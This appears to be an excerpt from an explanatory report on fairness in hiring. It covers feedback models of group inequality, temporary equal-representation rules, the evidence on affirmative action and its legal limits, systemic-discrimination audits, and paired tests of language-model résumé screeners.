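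This is close to the mechanism that Hu and Chen assume, in which one generation's jobs improve the next generation's chances, but it is more local. The employment that mattered was among nearby families of the same race and income, so a group's national standing may be too broad a measure.

The study also provides the best reason to doubt that gaps are fixed. Among children of low-income families, the earnings gap between white and Black people was 30% smaller for those born in 1992 than for those born in 1978, partly because the earnings of low-income white children fell. The gap between them and richer white children grew by 30% over the same period. Chetty and colleagues attribute both changes to parental employment. Feedback that can widen one gap and narrow another within 14 years doesn't seem to keep every group in the same position.

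These figures still don't establish a value of $b$. A 30% fall in 14 years is faster than the illustration's 29% a generation, but parents' employment changed for many reasons besides hiring rules. The study shows what happens to children when their community's employment changes. Hu and Chen ask whether a community's employment would recover by itself under one hiring bar, which is a harder question to answer.

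Segregation probably affects whether groups stay unequal under a group-blind hiring rule. Bowles and Sethi studied a model in which people acquire skills more easily if their social contacts are better off. They found that group differences can last for generations without discrimination or differences in ability if social networks are segregated enough. Above a certain level of integration, the inequality can't last. Chaudhuri and Sethi (2003), in *Statistical Discrimination with Neighborhood Effects*, found a similar threshold for employers' negative stereotypes.

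The illustration also has such a threshold. In the case where the gap grows ($b = 1.1$), suppose that a worker's chances depend partly on how many people in the other group got jobs, because the two groups share some schools and friends. Once the other group has more than about 8% of the weight, the gap shrinks from one generation to the next, with no change to the hiring rule.

Evidence on the theory of self-confirming beliefs is mixed too. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) tested the model with affirmative action in a laboratory and found that participants invested more than the theory's pessimistic case predicted. *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Lang and Lehmann) reviewed the main theories of discrimination and concluded that none could yet explain the racial gaps in both wages and employment. Investment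 feedback is therefore best understood as one of several plausible causes of lasting inequality.

### Few places make a given gap matter more

In the illustration, 40% of workers pass, but many employers accept a much smaller share of applicants. A stricter bar lowers the impact ratio even if the skill gap between the groups stays the same. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.

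| Share of A above the bar | Share of B above the bar | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 9% | 0.45 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 0.24 |

With these groups, an employer passes the four-fifths rule if it rejects only the weakest applicants but fails it badly if it hires only the very best. Bell curves thin out quickly at the ends, so a small shift in a group's average makes a large proportional difference to the number of its members above a high cutoff.

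Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derived a general formula for this effect. They define $D$ as the higher-scoring group's selection rate divided by the other group's, the inverse of the impact ratio. For high cut-offs,

$$D \propto \exp(z \cdot \rho \cdot \Delta)$$

where $z$ is the cut-off, $\Delta$ is the gap between the groups' averages, both in standard deviations, and $\rho$ is the accuracy of the ranking, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect accuracy. Because the three multiply, an improvement in accuracy has a bigger effect when places are scarce.

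Greater accuracy raises the disparity because a noisy ranking puts some members of the lower-scoring group above the bar by chance. With $\rho = 0.5$, a bar that 5% of A clears lets through 2.9% of B, compared with 1.6% under a perfect ranking. An employer that replaces a crude résumé filter with a better model could therefore see its impact ratio fall, even though the new model isn't biased against anyone in the ordinary sense.

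This holds when the noise is the same for both groups. Moon and colleagues expect the disparity to grow if accuracy is worse only for the lower-scoring group. Fang and Moro describe a related 1996 result by the economists Cornell and Welch. When jobs are few and employers have better information about one group, that group gets a larger share of the jobs even if both groups have equal average skill, because more of its candidates look outstanding.

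Moon and colleagues tested their formula on 20,000 simulated people in two groups whose averages differed by half a standard deviation. When the top 5% got a place, the groups' selection rates were 7.4% and 2.6%, an impact ratio of 0.35. New York's median-based audit formula would give about 0.67 for the same two groups.

Their real data came from 583 families in Toronto's child welfare system and about 135,000 breast cancer patients in the United States, not from hiring. They varied accuracy by adding noise to existing scores, and they say it remains open whether the pattern holds in markets. The cancer data also show that the amplified gap doesn't always hurt the group that is worse off. When only 5% of patients could get priority, a model that ranked them by their risk of dying would give it to 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients. In hiring, where the person with the higher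 score gets the job, the gap would normally hurt a group with fewer resources for acquiring skills.

The gap left by unequal investment also closes more slowly when jobs are scarce. In the illustration with $b = 0.8$, it shrinks by 29% a generation if 40% of workers get jobs, but by only 22% if 10% do.

Moon and colleagues suggest that auditors report disparities at a range of cut-offs, which would be easy to add to an audit like New York's. They also suggest deliberate imprecision, such as treating all candidates within a band as equal and choosing among them by lottery. If the employer in the table set the bar at the level that 20% of A clears and hired a quarter of those above it at random, 5% of A would still get jobs, and B's impact ratio would rise from 0.32 to 0.45. The average quality of the employer's hires would fall somewhat. The half-standard-deviation gap would remain in the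 next round of hiring unless the extra jobs for B made skills easier to acquire for the people who came after.

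## Temporary equal representation at entry to the labour market

Hu and Chen propose a temporary hiring rule to close the investment gap. Employers would have to hire the same share of each group into first jobs, but could then judge workers purely on their performance. The extra first jobs would improve the disadvantaged group's reputation and make skills easier for its next generation to acquire, until employers applying the same standard to everyone would hire equal shares of each group without the rule.

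### How the rule works

Hu and Chen divide careers into a temporary labour market, where workers get a first skilled job, and a permanent one, where they later move between jobs and build up a record. In the temporary market, an employer that wants to hire 40% of workers must hire 40% of each group. It still prefers the people who have invested most in skills, so it sets a separate investment threshold for each group.

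In the permanent market, employers ignore group membership and hire anyone with a good enough record. If a worker who always tries hard gets a good result 90% of the time, bad luck could still pull that worker's record below 90%, so employers allow a margin that narrows as the record grows. By Hu and Chen's formula, the margin must exceed about 17 percentage points after 20 results and 9 points after 100.

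The equal representation rule applies at entry because a later rule would not help people whom employers had already shut out of skilled work.

### Equal shares in the illustration

In the previous section's illustration with $b = 1$, a single bar gives jobs to 60% of group A and 20% of group B in every generation. To hire 40% of each group, employers have to take everyone with an ability of at least 0.6. Members of group A acquire skills more easily, so they can reach a higher bar than members of group B with the same ability.

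| Generation | Bar for A | Bar for B | A hired | B hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 1 | 1 | 60% | 20% |
| Under the rule | 1.5 | 0.75 | 40% | 40% |
| After the rule | 1 | 1 | 40% | 40% |

One generation of equal representation is enough here. The children of both groups then face the same costs, and a single standard admits equal shares of each group from then on.

While in force, the rule fails the paired test and individual fairness, because an applicant from A with a skill level of 1.2 gets no job but an applicant from B with 0.8 does. An auditor who ran only these checks would object to hiring in the one generation that ended the gap and approve it in all the generations that kept the gap going. The rule would pass a counterfactual fairness check, since everyone with an ability above 0.6 gets a job whatever their group.

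The rule takes longer to work if a group's standing depends on more than one past generation. If it depends on the average of the last two, employers need separate bars for the two groups for two generations, 1.5 and 0.75 in the first and 1.2 and 0.86 in the second, before a single bar works. If the government dropped the rule after one generation, the gap would partly reopen and become permanent, with the groups settling at about 47% and 33%.

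### Why the gap closes

Hu and Chen's Theorem 3.1 states that under the rule, the two groups converge to a single steady state with equal reputations, however far apart they start. The proof tracks the gap between them through one full cycle.

Under equal shares, the workers whom employers hire from each group have the same spread of ability. But fewer of those from B are qualified, because they cleared a lower bar. Let $\gamma$ be the share of a group's hires who are qualified and $g$ the share who produce good results. Then

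$$g_A - g_B = \varepsilon\,(\gamma_A - \gamma_B), \qquad \varepsilon = F_U\,(p_H - p_U) - F_Q\,(p_H - p_Q)$$

Here $p_H$ is the chance of a good result with high effort, and $p_Q$ and $p_U$ are the chances for qualified and unqualified workers who make little effort. $F_Q$ and $F_U$ are the shares of qualified and unqualified workers for whom high effort isn't worthwhile. Because $\varepsilon$ always lies between −1 and 1, the gap in results is smaller than the gap in qualifications.

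For example, suppose workers who make an effort have a 90% chance of producing good results, while those who make little effort have a 50% chance if they are qualified and a 20% chance if they are not. If 30% of qualified workers and 60% of unqualified workers make little effort, then 78% of qualified workers and 48% of unqualified workers produce good results, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. If 80% of A's hires and 60% of B's are qualified, 72% of A's hires and 66% of B's produce good results. The 20-point gap in qualifications becomes a six-point gap in results.

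Reputation is calculated over all of a group's members, including those without skilled jobs, so with 40% of each group hired, these results give reputations of 29% and 26%. A single hiring bar that let in 60% of A and 20% of B would give reputations of 43% and 14%, even if 72% of each group's hires did well. Hiring equal shares at entry removes the part of the gap that comes from different hiring rates.

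Finally, reputation affects how many members of the next generation become qualified. Hu and Chen treat this step as one that can't widen the gap, so the whole cycle must shrink it. The Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the market settles at the same point wherever it starts. As the reputations converge, so do the two bars, and the rule "continually slackens until it recedes into disuse".

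This last step is the weakest part of the proof. Hu and Chen assume that a better reputation makes people more likely to qualify, but not how much more likely. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) models people who weigh the costs and benefits of investing, and finds that gaps in such models typically don't shrink in this way. The proof still has some room for error, because with $\varepsilon$ at 0.3 the gap shrinks as long as a one-point difference in results leads to a difference of less than 3.3 points in the next generation's qualifications.

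The theorem also covers a market where the rule stays in force. In the illustration with $b = 1.1$, where gaps grow by themselves, a one-point gap that arose by chance after the rule ended would grow to about five points in ten generations. Keeping the rule would correct such a gap, and it would cost employers nothing while the groups were equal.

### Who gains and who loses

According to Hu and Chen's Theorem 3.2, some workers are better off and none are worse off in the equal steady state than in the unequal one under group-blind hiring. Economists call this a Pareto improvement. To see how this can happen in the illustration, suppose that only people with an ability of at least 0.7 find it worthwhile to work hard enough for a permanent job.

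| | Single bar | Equal shares at entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that A's members need for a first job | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ability that B's members need for a first job | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share of A in permanent jobs | 30% | 30% |
| Share of B in permanent jobs | 20% | 30% |

Members of B with abilities between 0.7 and 0.8 gain permanent jobs. Members of A with abilities between 0.4 and 0.6 lose their first jobs, but they would never have got permanent ones.

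The result holds only while employers want more skilled workers than they can find. In the example, the share of the workforce in permanent jobs rises from 25% to 30%. If demand were already met, the extra workers would lower the skilled wage, and A's members would be worse off. The abstract of Hu and Chen's 2017 version claimed the improvement without this condition. To explain why employers who want more workers don't simply raise pay, the 2018 version suggests that higher pay might attract weaker applicants, or that employers might be colluding to keep wages down.

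Even when demand is unsatisfied, "none are worse off" applies only to permanent jobs, since a fifth of group A loses a first job and its pay. The gain also depends on the ability a permanent job requires. If that were 0.85, every qualified member of B would already have got a first job under the single bar, and nobody would gain.

Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover the years in between, when Hu and Chen warn that outcomes "are by no means guaranteed to satisfy any notions of fairness", for individuals or for groups. In the illustration, a quarter of all first jobs in the generation under the rule go to different people than they would under a single bar. The members of A who miss out did nothing to cause the gap. A defender of the rule can answer that a single bar excludes just as many members of B, who have more ability, in every generation.

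During the transition, an employer that stops holding all applicants to the same bar can also expect to hire fewer qualified workers, while much of the benefit goes to other employers and later workers. A firm therefore has little reason to adopt the rule alone.

### When an easier bar discourages training

Coate and Loury showed that requiring equal promotion rates can make the disadvantaged group less skilled. Their argument applies to the previous section's example of self-confirming beliefs, where 80% of one group and 40% of the other have trained. Employers in that example promote 84% of the more trained group, including everyone with an unclear test result.

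If the smaller group makes up less than about 19% of the workforce, an employer that has to equalise promotion rates does better by promoting more of that group than by turning away good workers from the larger one. To reach a promotion rate of 84%, it has to promote everyone in the smaller group with an unclear result and two thirds of those who clearly failed. Training is worth much less if most people who fail get promoted anyway.

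| Round | Share of small group trained | Failed candidates promoted | Chance of promotion that training adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% | 27 points |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 22 points |
| 3 | 22% | 74% | 20 points |
| Steady state | 20% | 75% | 20 points |

The impact ratio is 1.00 in every round, while the share of the small group that trains falls by half. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. If the government then withdrew the rule, employers would go back to rejecting unclear results and the share that trains would return to 40%.

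Coate and Loury also proved that equal rates are certain to remove the stereotype under some conditions. Roughly, this happens if the test gives little information about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even with the strongest incentives.

Hu and Chen avoid the worst of the problem by assuming that employers see exactly how much each applicant has invested. Nobody is hired without investing the required amount, and workers then have to earn a good record. Real employers rely on imperfect tests, so the risk depends on how far below a passing result they have to hire to fill their quota.

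Employers in the example could set a minimum standard by promoting everyone in the small group with an unclear result but nobody who had clearly failed. The group's promotion rate would at first be only 52%. But training would now add 80 percentage points to a worker's chance of promotion, so 80% of the group would train and the two groups' promotion rates would soon be equal.

Coate and Loury prefer to pay the workers. A bonus for members of the disadvantaged group who get the better job raises the reward for training, whatever standard employers set. In the example, a bonus worth 30% of the job's value would induce 52% of the group to train, which is enough for employers to start accepting unclear results. The government could then phase the bonus out. Like a quota, paying employers to promote the group encourages them to lower the standard. But a bonus for workers fails if employers promote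 nobody from the group, since no one then expects to collect it. Coate and Loury think affirmative action may be the only remedy in that case.

They also consider groups whose training costs really differ, as in Hu and Chen's model. If the bar is already so low that lowering it further weakens the incentive to train, a modest push towards equal rates narrows the gap in jobs but widens the gap in skills. If the bar is so high that few people try for it, lowering it encourages training and narrows both gaps. Group B in the illustration, where only a fifth can reach the single bar, seems closer to the second case.

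### When extra selections harm the group

Equal shares can also hurt a group without any change in incentives. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a model of bank loans, in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Banks lose more from a default than they earn from a repaid loan, so they lend less than would be best for a disadvantaged group's average score. Lending somewhat more raises that average, but lending far more lowers it.

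The same logic can apply to hiring. Suppose a worker gains one point on their record for succeeding in a job and loses one for failing. An employer gains one unit from a success and loses three from a failure, so it hires only people with at least a 75% chance of success. Group B's chances are spread evenly from 0 to 80%.

| Share of B hired | Success rate among those hired | Change in B's average record |
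|---|---|---|
| 6% (employer's own choice) | 78% | +0.03 |
| 38% (best for B) | 65% | +0.11 |
| 69% | 53% | +0.03 |
| 83% | 47% | −0.06 |

If group B is small, an employer under a parity rule will hire from it at roughly the rate it already hires from group A. The rule helps B as much as possible if that rate is 38%, but leaves B worse off than having no rule if it is 83%. This harm is less likely in jobs with few places, where a parity rule requires fewer extra hires.

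Liu and colleagues assume that a rejection leaves a person's score unchanged on average. A long period without work can damage an applicant's record, so their model may understate the benefit of extra hiring. They also proved that the case for parity is stronger when an institution systematically underrates the disadvantaged group. As an alternative to parity, they suggest choosing the selection rate that most improves the group's average score while limiting the institution's loss. This would require a reliable forecast of how people fare after selection.

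Liu and colleagues followed a single round of decisions. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, studied repeated rounds and found cases in which statistical parity breaks an equality that would otherwise have emerged. In other cases it restores equality but may leave the groups less qualified. One reason, according to *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (2021), is that turning away qualified members of one group to equalise selection rates lowers average qualifications.

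Hu and Chen's favourable result therefore depends on how people's qualifications respond to selection. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) similarly finds that separate policies for each group can lead to an equitable steady state under certain conditions. It proposes support for rejected as well as accepted applicants.

### Evidence from temporary policies

The best evidence on whether temporary measures have lasting effects comes from US federal contractors. President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965 required them to make good-faith efforts to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Firms with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write a plan with goals and timetables. These duties ended when a firm stopped being a contractor.

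Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used this turnover to study 36,030 workplaces that became subject to the duty and later left it between 1978 and 2004. Miller compared them with workplaces whose firms never held a contract. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees at the studied workplaces followed the same trend as in the comparison group. Five years after the duty began, that share was about 0.8 percentage points higher, from an average of 13.5%. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the duty ended.

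Miller thinks it unlikely that firms kept up their efforts because they hoped for another contract. After four years without a contract, only about 8% of former contractors got one in the following year, yet the Black share kept rising. It also rose at a similar pace whether or not a firm later won another contract.

These results show that a temporary duty can have lasting effects, but not that Hu and Chen's feedback caused them. A rule that applies to one firm barely changes the reward for training across the labour market, so Miller doubts that workers' investment explains the pattern. Miller thinks it more likely that the duty led employers to invest in better recruitment and screening, such as personnel specialists and job tests, which they kept using afterwards. If employers had been worse at judging Black applicants, better screening would have raised the Black share.

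The effect seems to have disappeared in later years. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, found no increase in the Black share of the workforce at firms that became subject to the order between 2001 and 2014. They found that firms could comply with the law on paper without making changes that affected their workforce. In the Census Bureau's version of the paper, even randomized audits had no effect, which suggests weak enforcement.

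Stricter quotas had lasting but limited effects in US police departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Affirmative Action Law* describes federal court rulings on minority preferences in employment as a remedy for civil rights violations. In the 1970s, courts imposed racial hiring quotas on some police forces. According to Miller, a 2012 study by Miller and Segal found that the Black share of officers rose relative to national trends. After the court orders ended, the share stopped growing but didn't fall.

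Evidence from quotas for women is mixed. Indian law reserves the post of village council chief for women in randomly chosen councils. In *Powerful Women*, Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009) found that after ten years of the policy, women were more likely to stand for and win unreserved seats in villages where the post had been continuously reserved. Men in villages that had had a female chief also stopped rating female leaders as less effective, although they still preferred male ones.

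Norway's 2003 law required companies to give each sex at least 40% of their board seats. In *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?*, Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019) found that the new female directors were better qualified than their predecessors, but that other women in the same companies saw no clear benefit. Women's enrolment in business degrees didn't change either. The enrolment result is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the investment response that Hu and Chen rely on, but it is a weak test because the quota applied at the top of a career and the study covered only the quota's first years.

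### What the law allows

US law prohibits the most direct version of Hu and Chen's rule. Title VII bans separate test cut-offs, so a company couldn't set the bar on a screening test at 1.5 for one group and 0.75 for another.

In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), however, the Supreme Court upheld a plan that resembles the rule. The plan reserved half the places in a factory's craft-training programme for Black workers until their share of craft jobs matched their share of the local workforce. The Court emphasised that the plan was temporary and still left places for white workers. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it let a public employer consider sex as one factor in a promotion. The Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions didn't overrule these cases, but it makes relying on them much riskier.

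On January 21, 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14173 revoked Executive Order 11246 and directed the Labor Department to stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action. It left in place separate statutes that require contractors to take affirmative action for disabled people and veterans. Miller's results suggest that contractors' earlier gains might survive, but the workplaces in that study stopped being subject to the duty one at a time, while other employers remained subject to it, whereas the 2025 order released all contractors at once.

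EU law gives governments more freedom to favour under-represented groups. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states keep or adopt specific advantages for the under-represented sex, and a 2000 directive permits measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to race or ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice limits preferences in hiring. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. It is more lenient about training, and in *Badeck* (2000) it accepted a German rule that set aside at least half of the training places for women in occupations where they were scarce, provided that enough women applied and men could also train elsewhere.

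## How past discrimination reaches the résumé that a check takes as given

In Hu and Chen's model, two groups develop different skills because acquiring skills is harder for one of them. People with the same skills can also have different résumés, because a résumé depends partly on other people's decisions, such as whether to give the applicant a first job or a good reference. If some of those people discriminated, an employer who treats identical résumés identically will still make hiring decisions that reflect that discrimination.

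### A race-blind rule at a power company

Duke Power required a high school diploma for transfers within the company. The rule was the same for everyone, but it shut out capable Black employees who lacked diplomas partly because of discrimination in secondary schools. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against the company because the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work.

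Suppose 100 white and 100 Black employees can all do the better job, but only 80 of the white employees and 40 of the Black employees have diplomas. A rule requiring a diploma passes the paired test, because changing only an employee's race never changes the result. It passes individual fairness if similarity between employees is measured by their diplomas, but fails if it is measured by their ability to do the job. The rule accepts 40% of the Black employees and 80% of the white employees, so the impact ratio is 0.5, well below four-fifths.

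### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) defines total discrimination as the difference in outcomes between equally qualified members of two groups. It divides this difference into direct discrimination, which comes from group membership itself, and systemic discrimination, which arises because discrimination in other decisions has changed what the applications contain.

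Let $R(g, h)$ be the share of applicants an employer calls back when they belong to group $g$ and have the work histories typical of group $h$, with $w$ for white and $b$ for Black. Everyone in the comparison is equally qualified. Then

$$\underbrace{R(w,w) - R(b,b)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{R(w,w) - R(b,w)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{R(b,w) - R(b,b)}_{\text{systemic}}$$

The direct part is the gap between people of different races with the same history, and the systemic part is the gap between people of the same race with different histories. In the Duke Power example, which uses diplomas instead of work histories, the direct part is zero and the systemic part is 40 percentage points.

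The size of the systemic part depends on what "equally qualified" means. Bohren and colleagues call this the reference qualification and leave the choice to the researcher.

| People count as equally qualified if they have | Total discrimination then includes |
|---|---|
| the same application | direct discrimination only |
| the same ability to do the job | also the effect of biased evidence about that ability |
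| the same record before their first job | also the effect of earlier hiring decisions, including on skills |
| anything at all (no condition) | the whole gap between the groups |

Bohren and colleagues describe three imaginary economists who study racial bias in doctors' recommendations for cancer screening. A nurse writes a file from each patient's history, and a doctor uses it to decide. The first economist gives doctors identical files and finds that they slightly favour Black patients. The second has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that white patients do slightly better, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same underlying cancer status and finds that white patients do much better, because Black patients are less likely to know whether their relatives had cancer. Each economist correctly answers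 a different question. A paired test of hiring software measures the same kind of bias as the first economist's study, which starts from the finished file.

One objection is that researchers can get a large figure for systemic discrimination by choosing an early enough starting point. Some differences between applicants come from their own choices, such as taking a job with flexible hours. Bohren and colleagues acknowledge an open debate over whether to count these differences when upbringing shaped the choice. Their framework doesn't settle this, but researchers using it must state their starting point.

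### Biased evidence and missing skills

Two people with the same ability can look different on paper. The first version of Bohren and colleagues' paper uses criminal records as an example. If police discriminate, equally qualified Black applicants are more likely to have a record, and a race-neutral rule about records then treats them worse. Salary history can work the same way. Bohren and colleagues cite an experiment by Agan, Cowgill and Gee in which applicants disclosed their previous pay, which was lower on average for women, as it is in reality. Employers showed little bias between men and women who disclosed the same salary, but women still did worse because the salaries they disclosed were lower.

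An employer who knows the size of such a bias can in principle correct for it. But when the evidence about one group is less precise rather than biased, as with a test calibrated on men, adjusting the scores can't recover the missing information, so the employer has to collect more.

Past discrimination can also prevent people from acquiring skills, for instance by keeping them out of jobs that provide training. Their résumés then describe them accurately, and reading those résumés more generously won't give them the skills. The December 2023 revision of Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), a working-paper version of the article, shows how the effects of one employer's discrimination can spread to another. In an online experiment, 100 people chose how many tasks to complete for two simulated companies. One company openly paid members of one group less for the same result, and the second paid everyone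 by the same rule. Members of the disfavoured group chose to do less work, so the second company paid them about 20% less.

Work experience can belong in either category, since a first job both teaches skills and makes an applicant look more promising. The distinction matters for remedies, but the experiments on work experience described below can't separate the two effects.

### The iterated audit

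Bohren and colleagues add a third application to the ordinary paired test, and call the design an iterated audit. In the version for race, the researcher:

1. chooses a reference qualification, such as education and everything else on the résumé before the first job;
2. finds out how often white and Black applicants with that qualification get the first job;
3. creates set A, which has white names and the work histories typical of white applicants;
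4. creates set B, which has Black names and the same work histories as set A;
5. creates set C, which has Black names and the work histories that earlier discrimination leaves Black applicants with;
6. asks employers to assess all three sets.

The gap between A and B is direct discrimination, the gap between B and C is systemic, and the gap between A and C is the total.

The December 2023 working paper used this design with 208 hiring managers who were looking for employees. Bohren and colleagues based the histories on a 2003 field study by Devah Pager, in which 34% of white applicants and 14% of equally qualified Black applicants got past the first stage for entry-level jobs. They gave entry-level experience to two of the six résumés in each of sets A and B, and to one of the six in set C. Each manager rated four résumés from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to hire the person. The researchers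 promised to match managers with real candidates who resembled the résumés they rated highly, which gave managers a reason to rate carefully.

| Comparison | Gap in rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.46 | total |
| A and B | 0.08 | direct |
| B and C | 0.39 | systemic |

The total gap is about 20% of a standard deviation. The direct part is small and statistically insignificant, so a paired test with these managers would have shown no clear discrimination. The researchers had also told the managers about Pager's finding that employers contacted Black applicants less often.

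The estimate for the systemic part is large but significant only at the 10% level. Sets B and C differ by one line of experience on one résumé in six, so that line would have to be worth about 2.3 points on the ten-point scale, nearly a full standard deviation, to lower the average by 0.39. Chance may have enlarged the estimate. The study also measured managers' ratings rather than hires, and managers might rate candidates differently with a real vacancy to fill.

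### Two rounds of hiring

In the published article, Bohren and colleagues replaced this experiment with two new ones. The figures below come from the October 2024 draft (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024).

In one of the new experiments, the researchers sent about 1,000 fictitious applications for real entry-level sales jobs at five car-parts and car-sales companies, including AutoZone and Napa. They varied the applicant's name and whether the résumé listed one previous job at a similar firm nearby.

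| | White names called back | Black names called back | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 0.52 |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 0.87 |

Experience raised the callback rate by 9.5 percentage points on average. It also reduced the racial gap from about 12 points among applicants without experience to 4 among those with it, although this change is significant only at the 10% level. An auditor who tested these firms only with experienced applicants would get a callback ratio above four-fifths.

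To estimate how callbacks affect later hiring, Bohren and colleagues surveyed 107 hiring managers, who estimated that 55% of called-back applicants without experience would get an offer, compared with 71% of those with experience. The researchers also counted local job openings and found a median of eight. They calculated that in a market of that size, total discrimination in the second round of hiring is nearly double direct discrimination alone.

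The following reconstruction is this report's own and uses only those figures. It assumes that everyone applies to every local opening in both rounds, that employers decide independently, and that anyone who gets a first job lists it on their second application. The last three columns show the racial gap in the chance of getting a job in the second round, in rounded percentage points.

| Local openings | White applicants who get a first job | Black applicants who get a first job | Total gap | Direct | Systemic |
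|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7.1 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 53% | 31% | 20.6 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 70% | 45% | 19.7 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| 18 | 93% | 74% | 6.8 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

With one opening, few people of either race get a first job, so their work histories barely differ. With 18 openings, most people eventually find work. The systemic part of discrimination is largest in between, so Bohren and colleagues recommend concentrating policies against discrimination in first jobs on medium-sized markets.

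The claim that about half the gap is systemic also depends on the order of the comparison. The table measures the value of a work history by how employers treat Black applicants. If we instead gave white applicants the histories typical of Black applicants and measured the loss, the systemic part with eight openings would be only 4.0 of the 19.7 points. It would be smaller because a first job raises a Black applicant's chance of getting the second from 45% to 82%, but a white applicant's only from 70% to 86%. Bohren and colleagues note that the order can matter and offer the average of the two results as a third option, which in this reconstruction makes about a third of the gap systemic.

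These companies aren't typical either. Bohren and colleagues chose the car industry because it had the widest racial gap in callbacks in an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. That experiment, described in the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), sent out over 83,000 applications. Nobody in the new experiment held a first job, so the results of the second round are calculated rather than observed.

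Most research on hiring discrimination does not follow applicants past the callback. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) cites a review of more than 100 audits of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 recorded job offers.

### Letters of recommendation

The other published experiment concerned gender. Bohren and colleagues had a language model write recommendation letters from identical résumés for jobs in science and technology, changing only whether the name was male or female. The letters differed. For example, one man "independently spearheaded" projects, while a woman "reliably developed and maintained" software.

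Set A paired male names with the letters written for men. Set B had female names and the same letters, with the pronouns changed. Set C had female names and the letters written for women. The researchers asked 296 hiring managers to rate the candidates and estimate the hourly wage each would earn.

| Comparison | Gap in hiring rating | Gap in expected wage |
|---|---|---|
| A and C (total) | 28.6% of a standard deviation | 31.4% of a standard deviation |
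| A and B (direct) | small, insignificant | small, insignificant, slightly favours women |
| B and C (systemic) | 26.6% | 42.7% |

Candidates in set A had expected wages 21% higher than those in set C. Nearly all the difference came from the letters, so a paired test that kept the letter fixed would have missed it.

Bohren and colleagues also controlled for the kinds of wording that earlier research had identified, such as words about ability, leadership and independence, but this barely reduced the gap. An employer who removed a list of biased words from letters before scoring them could therefore leave most of the gap in place.

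The experiment measures how managers react to letters that a model wrote, and letters by human referees might differ less or more between men and women. There is some evidence that they do differ. *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found that women in the academic job market receive fewer letters that stress ability and more that stress hard work.

### Paired tests of language models

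Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran paired tests on fourteen language models that employers might use for screening, all released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, they created four pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

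GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the thirteen newer models, seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and two more did so by smaller amounts that lose significance after a correction for testing many models at once. The other four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women.

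An average gap near zero would not show that a model ignores names, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the widest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers within about 15% of its pairs. Gao and colleagues suspect that the shift since 2023 comes from changes in how developers train models after the initial training stage, but they didn't test this.

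The study measures only direct discrimination, because the two candidates in each pair have the same work history. Suppose a model ignores names and advances 40% of applicants with experience and 20% of those without. In the reconstruction with eight openings, 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants have had a first job, so the model would advance 34% of the white applicants and 29% of the Black applicants. That five-point gap is wider than any racial gap Gao and colleagues found, but their test would not detect it.

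Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. Bohren and colleagues' framework allows that a preference for Black names could offset discrimination elsewhere, but nothing in Gao and colleagues' study suggests that the models' preferences match the size of any earlier bias. A preference based on the name alone would also help Black applicants equally, however much or little each had lost to discrimination.

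### Why informing evaluators did little

Telling people who evaluate résumés about past discrimination does not necessarily remove its effect on their ratings. The hiring managers in the 2023 experiment knew about the earlier discrimination and still gave lower ratings to the résumés it had damaged. Some may have believed that the missing experience meant missing skills, in which case the lower ratings were reasonable.

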